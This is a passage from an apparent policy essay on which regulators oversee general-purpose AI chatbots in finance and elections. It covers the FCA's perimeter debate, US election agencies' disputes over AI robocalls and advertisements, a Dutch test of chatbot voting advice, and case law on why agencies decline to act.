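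Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose tools outside the perimeter within three to six months. Lawyers and economists would examine how people use them for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and whether the existing definitions still work in a conversation. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or change nothing. For the longer term, Mills suggested that the FCA ask for a wider version of the critical third parties regime, which for now deals only with systemic problems, and for direct powers under the consumer law that the Competition and Markets Authority enforces. It could also ask for direct use of the Designated Activities Regime. Under that regime, the Treasury can subject a single activity to rules without requiring the company to get full authorisation.

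### The FCA's answer

The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, responded publicly on the day of the report, thanking Mills for a "rich, comprehensive report" and crediting the FCA's existing approach, which relies on broad principles and the Consumer Duty.

Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, addressed the question more specifically in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) quotes Rusu's warning that AI can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". Rusu asked AI providers for clear, consistent disclaimers. In Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), Rusu says that merely widening the FCA's remit is not the solution, and that the regulator wants people to understand where its remit ends.

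According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA is incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. The regulator says that general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit, but that a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. EconoTimes also reports a July survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed the information was regulated. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026), Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, told the trade press three days after the speech that the regulator would not press for new AI legislation.

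A disclaimer may correct users' mistaken belief that they are protected, but it does not make the answer better. People who have used a chatbot happily for months may also stop reading the disclaimer.

In its January report, the Treasury Committee of MPs criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers must know about the systems they are responsible for. It also wanted stress tests built around AI. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, but these introduce no new requirements.

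Fatchett (2026), of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, challenges the FCA's position that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice, while accepting that there are legal complications, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* The challenge has some force because British regulation is supposed to depend on the activity. If a chatbot and a purpose-built adviser recommend the same fund to the same person, it is odd that only one of them should need a licence. The FCA's distinction is closer to American device law, where regulation depends on the maker's purpose. The requirement that a firm act "by way of business" may justify the distinction, since a developer whose model sometimes recommends a fund is not obviously in the business of doing so. Mills wanted the FCA to examine that test.

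The distinction weakens once a chatbot can act. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, addresses technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The regulator is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). A company has to work out which of these activities need authorisation, and check again when it adds features. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company calling itself a technology provider makes no difference to whether it needs authorisation. A software update could therefore bring a developer within the FCA's remit.

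### What counts as investment advice in America

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Securities include shares, bonds and funds. An adviser must normally register with the SEC or a state and owes clients duties of care and loyalty. Companies that give automated investment advice already register.

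Suppose a subscriber tells a general chatbot her age and savings, and it advises her to buy a named fund. The advice concerns securities, and she pays the developer. The SEC's staff have long read "compensation" to include almost any economic benefit, even without a separate fee for the advice. The developer could reply that it sells a general assistant and isn't in the business of investment advice. That reply is weaker if the model gives specific recommendations every day, because the staff consider how regularly people give specific advice as well as how they describe themselves.

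The Act also excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let a man who had lost his adviser's registration after criminal convictions keep selling investment newsletters. He sent all his subscribers the same commentary, which the Court distinguished from a personal relationship with a client. A chatbot resembles the newsletter when it repeats general facts about funds, but not when it tailors its answer to a user's savings.

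As worded, the definition of an investment adviser can cover a general chatbot in some conversations and not in others. This makes registration awkward, because it applies to a whole company. The proposal to have the SEC review leading models would not settle the point either, because examining a model for dangers is different from registering its developer as an adviser.

### Should a financial regulator supervise the model?

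One argument for involving a financial regulator is fairness to regulated firms. A bank must show that any product it personally recommends suits the customer, while a developer offering much the same help does not have to. Mills fears that companies will profit from this gap. A chatbot company could take a fee for sending users to a lender, or sell the top place in its answers, before any regulator had decided whether this was arranging or promoting a loan. Financial regulation exists in large part to control such conflicts of interest, and a medical or security regulator would be poorly placed to notice them.

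Full authorisation would be a clumsy response, though. The FCA would have to vet the managers, finances and complaints procedures of a company whose model is mostly used to write emails and software. The company would have to recognise every conversation that might turn into advice, and the cheapest way to comply would be to train the model to avoid questions about money. Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional regulated advice, so many of the people who lost the chatbot's help would get no help elsewhere. Medical and legal regulators could claim authority over the same developer on equally good grounds, and their demands might conflict.

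The Designated Activities Regime offers a middle option. The Treasury could, for example, designate the recommendation of financial products by chatbots, and the FCA could then ban undisclosed payments from lenders. An inspector could check contracts and payments without assessing the model's abilities, and the rule would not affect what the model tells a patient. A rule requiring good advice would be harder to write, because the FCA would have to test the model's answers.

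Mills also wants the FCA to be able to assess the models that financial firms use, including general-purpose ones, instead of relying on the word of firms and developers. The FCA would do this through its AI Lab, where firms can already test their AI with the regulator. These assessments would be useful but would not by themselves give the FCA power over developers. Still, a regulator that finds a fault will be tempted to ask for a fix, and the FCA does not always wait for formal powers before it acts. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive points out that "buy now pay later" credit took about six years to come inside the regulatory perimeter and that the FCA had intervened well before then. That probably helped many borrowers, but a developer that receives an informal request about its model might reasonably ask what law it rests on.

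### The loan adviser inside the bank

In the running example, the bank's adviser overcharges applicants from poor districts. The bank holds each applicant's record and the adviser's recommendation, so its staff can compare the recommendations for people with similar records from different districts. If the bank skipped this check, American examiners couldn't cite the model-risk guidance, but they could still object to unsafe lending or a breach of the law.

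American law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, but living in a poor district isn't one of them. A bank could therefore treat these applicants badly without clearly breaking that rule, although in many cities living in a poor district is closely correlated with race. The FCA would have an easier case under the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to provide fair value and avoid foreseeable harm. In the EU, the postponed duties on credit scoring could also apply once they take effect.

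The bank may be able to fix the adviser without the developer. It could let its conventional scoring program choose the loan and the price, and use the language model only to explain them. The American guidance would then cover the decision again, because it covers the scoring program. If the bank still wanted the language model to choose, it would have to retest it after every update, and press the developer for changes or find another supplier. The supplier's overseers under DORA could help with an outage or a data leak, but unfair loans are outside their remit.

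### The loan adviser without a bank

Suppose a woman from one of the same districts asks the developer's general chatbot about a loan offer, and it tells her the high rate is normal for her circumstances, even though she could have borrowed for much less.

In the United States, the chatbot's answer is not investment advice, because a loan to her is not a security. The law against discrimination in lending applies to lenders and to people who regularly refer applicants to them, and the chatbot has neither made loans nor regularly referred applicants. In Britain, the FCA treats the general chatbot as outside its remit. The developer would probably need authorisation if it took a commission for introducing her to the lender, or let the chatbot apply for the loan on her behalf. Otherwise she would have to rely on general consumer law and show that the answer misled her.

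She is also unlikely to find out. The bank could discover its adviser's bias because it had records of what thousands of applicants were offered. The developer doesn't know whether she took the loan or what her neighbours pay, and the lender doesn't know that she asked a chatbot. If the chatbot gave the same poor advice to everyone in her district, no company or regulator would have the records needed to notice.

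## Who oversees a general model used in elections?

Elections are harder to oversee than medicine or finance. An official who corrects the political answers a company's model gives is interfering with speech that voters use to judge the government, and may owe the job to one of the parties. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. Election bodies register voters, count ballots or police campaign money, and few have any power over technology. Their laws barely cover the companies that make the software campaigns and voters use.

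In 2024 two American agencies disagreed over which of them could regulate AI in political advertising, and neither ended up doing so.

### Artificial voices on the telephone

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. The following month the FCC, which regulates telephone calls as well as broadcasting, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

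The FCC's ruling only put AI voices under the restrictions that already covered recorded ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although many headlines reported a ban. Callers generally need consent before using an AI voice to call a mobile phone. According to the Elias Law Group, campaigns may still call home landlines without consent, up to three times in thirty days, if people can opt out.

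The ruling didn't stretch the FCC's powers much, because the agency already regulated these calls and didn't have to decide whether a message was true. Akin's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* reports that Lingo Telecom, which had carried the New Hampshire calls, agreed to a $1 million penalty. The consultant behind the calls faced fines and civil damages, although a jury acquitted him of voter suppression.

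### A label for political advertisements

In May 2024 the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed requiring radio and television stations to ask political advertisers whether their advertisements contained AI-generated content. Stations would have to disclose any such content on air and in their public files. Inside Political Law (2024) reported that Brendan Carr, then a Republican commissioner, objected to the FCC stepping in.

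The FCC based the plan on broadcasters' duty to serve the public interest, which includes taking reasonable measures against deceptive material. Because federal law forbids stations from censoring candidates' advertisements, the plan banned nothing. It covered only images, audio and video (Federal Register, 2024), so it would not have applied to a chatbot's written answer about a registration deadline. The FCC did, however, mention the danger of false messages about when and where to vote.

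The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on money in federal campaigns, including the rules on what an advertisement must disclose about its sponsor. In a letter to Rosenworcel on 3 June, its chairman, Sean Cooksey (2024), argued that the plan invaded the FEC's exclusive jurisdiction and would "sow chaos" among campaigns. His best precedent was a 1988 appeals court decision that stopped the Postal Service from imposing its own disclaimers on letters soliciting political donations. He also objected that a rule could take effect only weeks before the election, and asked for a delay until after it.

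Three days later the FEC's vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, disagreed with Cooksey. She told Rosenworcel that "no one agency currently has the jurisdiction or capacity" to deal with the whole subject, and wanted both commissions to write rules within their own fields (Weintraub, 2024). Senate Republicans sided with Cooksey and accused the FCC of favouring certain political speech in a letter published by the Office of Senator Thune (2024). Axios (2024) warned that the dispute could end with no federal requirements.

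The FCC voted 3–2 along party lines in July to seek comment on the plan, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The FCC said its rule would complement whatever the FEC might do. But in comments for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, Cornrevere, Terr and Coleman (2024) accused the FCC of preparing "a regulatory land rush".

### The FEC declines

Public Citizen, an advocacy group, had already asked the FEC in July 2023 to make clear that the law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign advertisements. The FEC received more than 2,000 comments on the request.

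On 19 September 2024 the commissioners refused to write a rule, by three votes to one with two abstentions, according to the American Association of Political Consultants' *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. Their reason, according to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), was that the statute is "technology neutral" and already applies to fraud committed with AI. They adopted a non-binding interpretation to that effect. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) notes that the interpretation doesn't specify whether a deepfake (a fabricated recording of a real person) counts as fraud when it shows a candidate saying something they never said.

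*Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* explains how little the statute covers. The statute bars candidates and their agents from posing as an opponent or another party in a damaging way, and bars anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. In the 2000 election, a Republican campaign in California sent a letter attacking its Democratic opponent on what looked like the local Democrats' notepaper. The statute covered this because the letter misrepresented its source. A fake video of an opponent, openly labelled as coming from the rival campaign, would generally be legal under this provision. Cooksey compared such a video to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. The ban on posing as an opponent doesn't apply to outside groups.

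Cooksey also wrote that the FEC had no expertise in AI and had seen little of it in campaigns. His reading of the statute is persuasive, and several bills in Congress would have been unnecessary if the FEC already had the power. But in June he had told the FCC to stay out, partly because the FEC was considering the question itself. The two positions are legally consistent, because the FEC can have exclusive control over disclaimers without having general power over deception. In practice, the FEC opposed regulation by the FCC and then did not regulate the area itself.

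*Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard* defended the interpretation as a useful clarification and "a small piece of the puzzle".

### The 2026 midterms

By the midterm elections of November 2026, the FEC could not enforce even its old rules. It has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and most decisions need four votes. Cooksey resigned in January 2025, and President Trump dismissed Weintraub the following month. Further departures left only two commissioners, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). In October 2026 the agency could not open investigations, impose fines, write rules or give candidates formal guidance, according to Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026), which drew on CBS's report.

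The FCC had not made its labelling plan a rule either, and Carr was now its chairman. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) counted more than 200 political advertisements made with AI and reported that no federal regulation covered them.

The FCC was instead considering whether to loosen its rule on calls. On 31 August the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked it to let political callers use recorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) set a timetable that ended on 19 October, about two weeks before the vote. The request was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

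*FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports the Club for Growth's argument that AI calls would reach voters in more languages and improve polling. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". A waiver could also allow live conversations run by a language model, and Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that such a model might make false promises about a candidate. The FCC would then be setting the terms for a downstream use of general-purpose models, although the only tests in its statute are whether the voice is artificial and whether the person called has agreed.

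The FCC's other work that autumn shows why people worry about an overseer with a stake in the outcome. *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls* (Rowe, 2026) describes Carr's action against stations that had reported fabricated polls. False polls do harm, but Swenson reports that the FCC had become closely aligned with the president, and that ABC had sued over an unusually early review of its stations' licences, which it called retaliation for content Trump disliked. A labelling rule would have given Carr another reason to investigate stations. The FEC's balanced membership guards against that kind of misuse, but a few vacancies can shut the agency down.

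### A market regulator as "election cop"

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, tried to stay out of elections. In 2023 it blocked Kalshi, an exchange where people trade yes-or-no contracts on future events, from offering contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. It used a provision that lets it prohibit contracts that involve gaming or illegal activity and are against the public interest.

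Rostin Behnam, then the CFTC's chairman, argued in May 2024 that election contracts would put the agency "in the role of an election cop". The CFTC has to police fraud and manipulation in the markets it oversees. The price of an election contract moves with polls, rumours and reports of voting problems, so a fabricated poll or a fake video of a candidate might be an attempt to manipulate the market. The CFTC would have to investigate such cases, although Congress had given it no responsibility for elections.

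In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled for Kalshi in *KalshiEX v. CFTC*. She held that the provision concerns the event underlying the contract, that an election is neither a game nor a crime, and that the CFTC's fear of being given an unsuitable job could not change the provision's meaning. In October an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling because the agency had not shown that irreparable harm was likely in the meantime, and Kalshi offered its contracts before the presidential election. The CFTC, under new leadership, dropped its appeal in May 2025, so no appeals court decided whether Cobb was right.

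Since then the agency has come to support the markets. In early 2026 its new chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew a 2024 proposal to ban political contracts, and the CFTC argued in court that it alone oversees these exchanges, not state gambling regulators. Some small-scale election policing has followed. Kalshi disciplined a candidate for governor of California who had traded on his own race, and the CFTC's enforcement staff publicised the case as a warning to others. This falls far short of investigating ballots, but Behnam was right that allowing trading on an event gives the market's regulator an interest in the event itself.

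### The Dutch test of chatbots

The Dutch data protection authority, another unlikely regulator, chose to get involved in elections. It enforces privacy law and coordinates the country's oversight of algorithms. On 21 October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election, it published a test of the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat as voting advisers.

Dutch voters often use online tools such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which ask for opinions on policy statements and show which parties agree. The authority compared the chatbots with these tools. It gave the chatbots profiles of invented voters whose views matched particular parties, then recorded which party each chatbot put first.

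The answer was one of two parties, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Some parties, such as the Christian Democratic CDA, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly. The authority found no sign that the companies were steering voters deliberately and blamed the way chatbots work. It advised people not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked the companies to prevent that use.

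The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the two largest parties after the previous election, in 2023, so the models may have favoured the names that appeared most often in their training data. This is a guess, but it would explain a poor match without any political motive. The CDA went on to win 18 of the 150 seats.

The authority also pointed to the AI Act, under which systems for voting advice may count as high-risk. Even once the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin, they may not apply to these chatbots, because their makers offer them for general use. The Dutch authority tested all four chatbots, but the AI Office now oversees them under the Act because they run on their makers' own models.

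### Should a privacy regulator judge political balance?

The Dutch authority has some good qualifications. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent of ministers, a degree of independence that American agencies headed by presidential appointees usually lack. Privacy law also gives special protection to data about political opinions, and people reveal a lot of it when they ask a chatbot for voting advice.

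Its test took a voter whose views matched a party and checked whether the chatbot found that party. Officials therefore also avoided the hardest question, which was how often a fair chatbot should recommend the PVV. The test measures accuracy, and the correct answer comes from the parties' own positions. The outside tools also involve judgement, because somebody chooses and weighs the statements, but a political party can examine those choices and complain.

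To issue a fine or an order rather than a warning, the authority would need to set a pass mark, and a chatbot might pass on one set of statements and fail on another that suited a different party. Privacy law gives no guidance on which set to use. A privacy regulator could reasonably publish a test like this one as research and require companies to protect what users reveal about their politics. An electoral body with members from several parties, or one that all of them trust, would be better placed to choose the statements. If chatbots stopped giving voting advice, as the authority demands, nobody would need to judge whether that advice was balanced, but people who may never open StemWijzer would lose a source of help.

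### The voter assistant under American and European rules

In the running example, the election office's assistant made a simpler mistake by giving the wrong registration deadline. In the United States, the FEC has no role because no candidate has impersonated anybody, and the FCC has none because the assistant answers in writing on a website. The federal Election Assistance Commission certifies voting machines for states that want it, but this doesn't cover the assistant, which doesn't record votes.

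State officials can order the office to correct the assistant, and courts can help the people it misled. In October 2020, after a severed cable took down Virginia's voter registration website on the last day to register, a federal judge extended the deadline by two days. A judge can order such an extension without expertise in AI. If the office kept records of what the assistant told people, it could also work out who needs a correction.

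The same wrong date from the developer's general chatbot is harder to deal with. The election office may never hear of it. Laws against deceiving voters generally require intent, and the developer had none. A state attorney general might try using consumer protection law, but by then the deadline would have passed.

In the European Union, the office's assistant probably isn't high-risk, since it only informs voters. The AI Act still requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and data protection law applies if the office stores their questions. Neither rule ensures that the assistant gives the correct date. If a political party built a persuasive canvassing assistant on the same model, it would face the high-risk duties once those duties take effect. If a very large search engine gave the wrong date, the EU's law on online platforms would apply, because it requires the largest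 services to assess and reduce risks to elections.

Someone may also ask the official assistant whom to vote for. The underlying model could behave like the Dutch chatbots, and an election office that recommended a party would cause a scandal. Without the model agency's help, the office can instruct the assistant to decline and test whether it still declines when asked repeatedly.

### Scoring political answers

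If the model agency nevertheless added political fairness to its review, it would have a correct answer and fairly strong legal ground on questions about the registration deadline. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court did not doubt that a state may "prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". An unintentional error by a model is not intended to mislead, so this statement doesn't settle whether the government could punish one.

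A score for political balance has no such foundation. The agency would have to decide which positions on tax or immigration a balanced answer includes, and developers would train their models to match that list in order to score well. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws on how social media companies moderate posts, Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A review before release would raise a further objection, because American courts are especially hostile to requiring official permission to speak, and a developer that failed the review could not publish its model at all.

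In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded information from several AI companies because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on opposing antisemitism. The same kind of pressure would seem more legitimate coming from an agency that formally scored models' politics. If the review were voluntary, a developer might change its model's answers after a private request, and nobody outside would know. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing other people's speech, but that protection depends on a company being willing to complain.

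One weakness of the objection is that courts have not settled whether a model's answers are anybody's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. One argument against protection is that no person chose the words. Developers can answer that they chose how the model handles political questions, and users can point to their own right to receive information. I think the users' argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a company having a message.

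An agency could avoid most of these problems by testing whether a model can change people's minds by deception, on opposite sides of many issues, and reporting only how strong the effect was. The EU's code for model developers includes a similar danger, manipulation. Universities, newspapers and the developers themselves can score models for political balance and argue about the results, since the First Amendment restrains only the government.

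The election office can score its own assistant as strictly as it likes, because the assistant speaks for the office. A large government buyer has the same freedom, but can use it to influence the models everyone else uses. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". A developer that keeps one model for all its customers may find it cheapest to give voters the answers that satisfy the government's purchasing officers.

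## What happens when every agency declines?

Regulators have already declined to act on several parts of the running example. The FEC declined to write a rule on AI in campaign advertisements, Britain's FCA will not press for new AI legislation, and American device law does not cover general chatbots that make no medical claims. There are respectable reasons for each position. But if every regulator has a reason not to review chatbots' answers about chest pain, the result is a jurisdictional gap, and courts seldom order an agency to fill one.

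### Why agencies turn work down

*Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, a 2006 article by the law professor Jacob Gersen, examines how legislatures divide power among agencies. Jurisdiction overlaps when two agencies have power over the same matter, and it underlaps when statutes leave part of a subject to no agency. Legislators may create overlap on purpose, because agencies that compete for a task have a reason to become good at it. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss scholarship, mentions game-theoretic models of how Congress can benefit from overlap.

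A gap between agencies' responsibilities can appear even if no statute changes, as it did when general chatbots began to do work that device law and medical licensing had together covered.

Overlapping authority can also lead to neglect. William Buzbee, another law professor, calls this problem a regulatory commons, after the shared pasture that herders overgraze because each bears only part of the damage. Regulators who share a problem do too little about it. An agency that acts has to fund work that other regulators' decisions may undo, and if it does nothing, it is unlikely to be blamed for a situation that already existed. Victims may also not know which agency to petition.

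The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a different explanation in *Bureaucracy* (1989), arguing that officials often value autonomy more than a wider jurisdiction. By autonomy he meant having a task that is clearly theirs and few rivals or critics. They therefore avoid work that differs from their main mission or divides their supporters. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug cases for decades, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents. The derivatives regulator showed a similar reluctance when it complained about becoming an "election cop".

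Wilson's account suggests that an agency reviewing AI models may not spread into every field. The agency's security specialists might welcome medical testing if it brought praise and a larger budget, but refuse it if it angered doctors.

### The arithmetic of blame

These numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chatbot's bad advice will cause a scandal, which would bring regulators 90 units of blame. Three agencies could each claim some power over the chatbot. An agency that takes charge halves the chance to 5%, puts in effort equivalent to 2 units of blame, and bears all the blame if the scandal happens anyway. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 90 + 2 = 6.5. If nobody takes charge, the three agencies share the blame equally, and each has an expected loss of 0.10 × 90 ÷ 3 = 3.

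If no other agency takes charge, an agency's expected loss is 3 if it declines and 6.5 if it takes charge. If another agency has already taken charge, an agency that declines loses nothing. Each agency therefore declines whatever the others do, even though the total expected loss is 9 when no agency takes charge and only 6.5 when one does.

The number of agencies that could share the blame makes the difference:

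| Agencies sharing the blame if nobody acts | Expected cost to each of declining | Expected cost of taking charge | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.5 | Take charge |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Decline |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | Decline |

Extra money would not solve the problem. Even if the legislature paid for the work, an agency that took charge would face 4.5 units of expected blame, compared with 3 if it declined. If it had to cover the 2 units of cost itself, it would volunteer only if it could cut the chance of a scandal to about 1%. Such agencies would choose harms they can almost eliminate, and bad advice from a chatbot is unlikely to be one of them. Naming a responsible agency in advance works better, because that agency would act to avoid bearing all 9 units of blame itself.

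The example assumes that blame is a fair measure of harm, but it often isn't. Officials may also care about patients regardless of blame, and an agency that ignored a clear warning could get much more than a third of the blame. But if Buzbee is right that regulators seldom get blamed for the status quo, an agency that declines can expect even less blame than the 3 in the example. The Dutch data protection authority did volunteer to test chatbots before an election, but publishing a warning takes few resources and did not make the authority responsible for the chatbots' answers.

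### Drugs for executions

Most agency refusals to act attract little attention, but the FDA's refusal to police execution drugs was fought over in court for four decades. American law on such refusals starts with that dispute.

In 1980 death row prisoners asked the FDA to intervene against lethal injection. They argued that the FDA had approved the drugs for medical purposes, not for killing people, and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. They wanted warnings on the labels, seizure of the drugs from state prisons, and prosecutions. The FDA answered that its jurisdiction was unclear and that it should not interfere with the states' criminal justice systems. It said it would decline even if its jurisdiction were clear, because it generally pursued unapproved uses only when they involved a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

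In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FDA. Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion did not decide "the thorny question of the FDA's jurisdiction". It held that courts should presume they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Rehnquist reasoned that an agency has to consider whether it would win a case and whether its staff could do more good elsewhere, and that it can judge this better than a court can. He added that an agency generally doesn't coerce anyone when it declines to act, and he compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

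Congress can overcome the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. A statute on union elections, for example, required the Secretary of Labor to investigate members' complaints and to sue if he found probable cause, so courts could review his refusal to sue. The majority did not decide whether courts could review a refusal if an agency refused only because it believed it had no jurisdiction, or adopted a policy of inaction so extreme that it abdicated its responsibilities. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals while giving agencies broad discretion to set priorities.

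The prisoners had more success under a different part of the same statute. In 2009 the last American manufacturer of sodium thiopental, the anaesthetic in the usual sequence of execution drugs, stopped making it. Several states turned to a British wholesaler that had not registered with the FDA. The FDA held the first two shipments, then released them after the states explained what the drug was for. In 2011 it announced it would defer to law enforcement and let such shipments through.

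The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found this policy unlawful in *Cook v. Food & Drug Administration* (2013). Congress had written that the FDA "shall" request samples of drugs from unregistered factories, and that a drug that appears to break the law "shall be refused admission". The criminal provision in *Chaney* also used the word "shall", but Congress had left the FDA free to decide whether to recommend prosecution. The FDA objected that it oversees 21 million import entries a year, but the judges replied that the duty to take samples covered only drugs from unregistered factories.

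The FDA could still ignore thiopental sold within the country, as it pointed out in a later decision. In 2017 it blocked a shipment to Texas and expressly claimed jurisdiction over an execution drug, apparently for the first time. Texas sued. According to The Texas Tribune, the case had been waiting for a decision for more than two years when the Justice Department intervened.

That intervention was the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Food and Drug Administration Has Jurisdiction...* (2019), a legal opinion for the attorney general. It concluded that the FDA has no jurisdiction over articles intended for lawful executions. Its reasoning was that nobody could show such a drug to be "safe and effective" for its purpose, so regulating it would amount to banning it, although Congress has repeatedly authorised the death penalty. The journalist Zachary Brennan reported in *FDA to Follow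 DOJ Memo on Limiting its Regulation of Execution Drugs* (2019) that the FDA would follow the opinion as far as the court order on thiopental allowed.

The next year the D.C. Circuit disagreed with the Justice Department, holding in *In re Federal Bureau of Prisons' Execution Protocol Cases* (2020) that its own precedents apply the drug statute to lethal injections. It set aside the federal execution procedure to the extent that it allowed pentobarbital to be used without a prescription. But it refused to halt the executions, because the prisoners had not shown that the lack of a prescription was likely to cause them irreparable harm.

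The Justice Department's argument came from the Supreme Court's 2000 decision on tobacco. The FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no jurisdiction over cigarettes as customarily sold, then claimed jurisdiction in 1996. The Court rejected the claim, partly because Congress had passed its tobacco laws on the understanding that the FDA lacked this power. The FDA got authority over tobacco only when Congress passed a new law in 2009.

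An agency's refusal can therefore bind its future leaders. If the FDA spends years telling Congress that general chatbots are outside its jurisdiction, and Congress writes AI laws on that assumption, developers could cite the tobacco decision to challenge a later FDA attempt to regulate them. The cases also suggest why an agency might avoid claiming a product that fits its law badly. If a general chatbot were a medical device, the FDA would probably have to treat its sale as illegal until the developer got clearance for its medical functions. Officials who think that excessive may prefer not to claim jurisdiction over the chatbot.

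### Drones and glowing fish

In February 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring civilian drones safely into American airspace. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, soon asked the FAA for privacy rules. EPIC's *Privacy Cases* lists the topics it wanted the rules to consider, including limits on how operators use and keep collected data, and whether a person could get a restraining order against a drone. According to Next TV's *Court Denies Challenge to Lack of Drone Privacy Rules*, the FAA replied that the request might have merit but did not concern safety, and that it had other priorities and limited resources.

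EPIC sued twice. The appeals court in Washington dismissed the first case because EPIC had missed a 60-day deadline for challenging the refusal, and because the FAA's safety rule was still a proposal. Justia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. FAA* (2016) summarises the ruling, and NPSTC's *D.C. Court Dismisses EPIC Petition on FAA Drone Regs* (2016) quotes the judges as saying that the 2012 Act was "silent as to any privacy considerations".

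The FAA published the final rule that June without privacy provisions. EPIC challenged it, and the D.C. Circuit (2018) dismissed that case too, because EPIC could not show that any of its members had suffered an injury that gave them standing to sue, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. FAA* (2018). Six years after the petition, no court had decided whether the FAA should have dealt with privacy.

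The FAA had a good case for declining to regulate drone privacy. Its engineers know how to keep aircraft from colliding, but that doesn't help them decide how long a company may store a video of somebody's garden. However, the United States has no general privacy regulator to take over the question. Several states passed their own laws on drone surveillance, and in 2016 companies and campaigners agreed on voluntary practices in talks that the Commerce Department convened, but these covered only part of the problem.

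The FDA's refusal to regulate the GloFish, an aquarium zebrafish that glows because of an added gene, is easier to defend. In December 2003 the agency declined to act because people do not eat aquarium fish and it had no evidence that glowing zebrafish threatened the environment more than ordinary ones, which shops had sold for years. It could probably have claimed authority over the fish by treating the added gene as a drug, as it later did with Oxitec's mosquitoes. Campaigners sued, and in 2006 a federal judge dismissed the case, relying on *Chaney*.

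No other federal agency was an obvious alternative, since the glowing zebrafish was neither a crop nor a pesticide. The FDA's decision was therefore the only federal one, and the agency explained it in a few sentences. It seems to have been right about the risk in the United States, where most waters are too cold in winter for a tropical fish. But the risk depends on the place, and in 2022 researchers reported glowing zebrafish breeding in streams in Brazil.

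### The refusal that failed

In 1999 a group of private organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003. It argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over climate change and that using such a power would be unwise even if it had one. It preferred voluntary programmes, and it worried that domestic rules would weaken the president's position in negotiations with developing countries.

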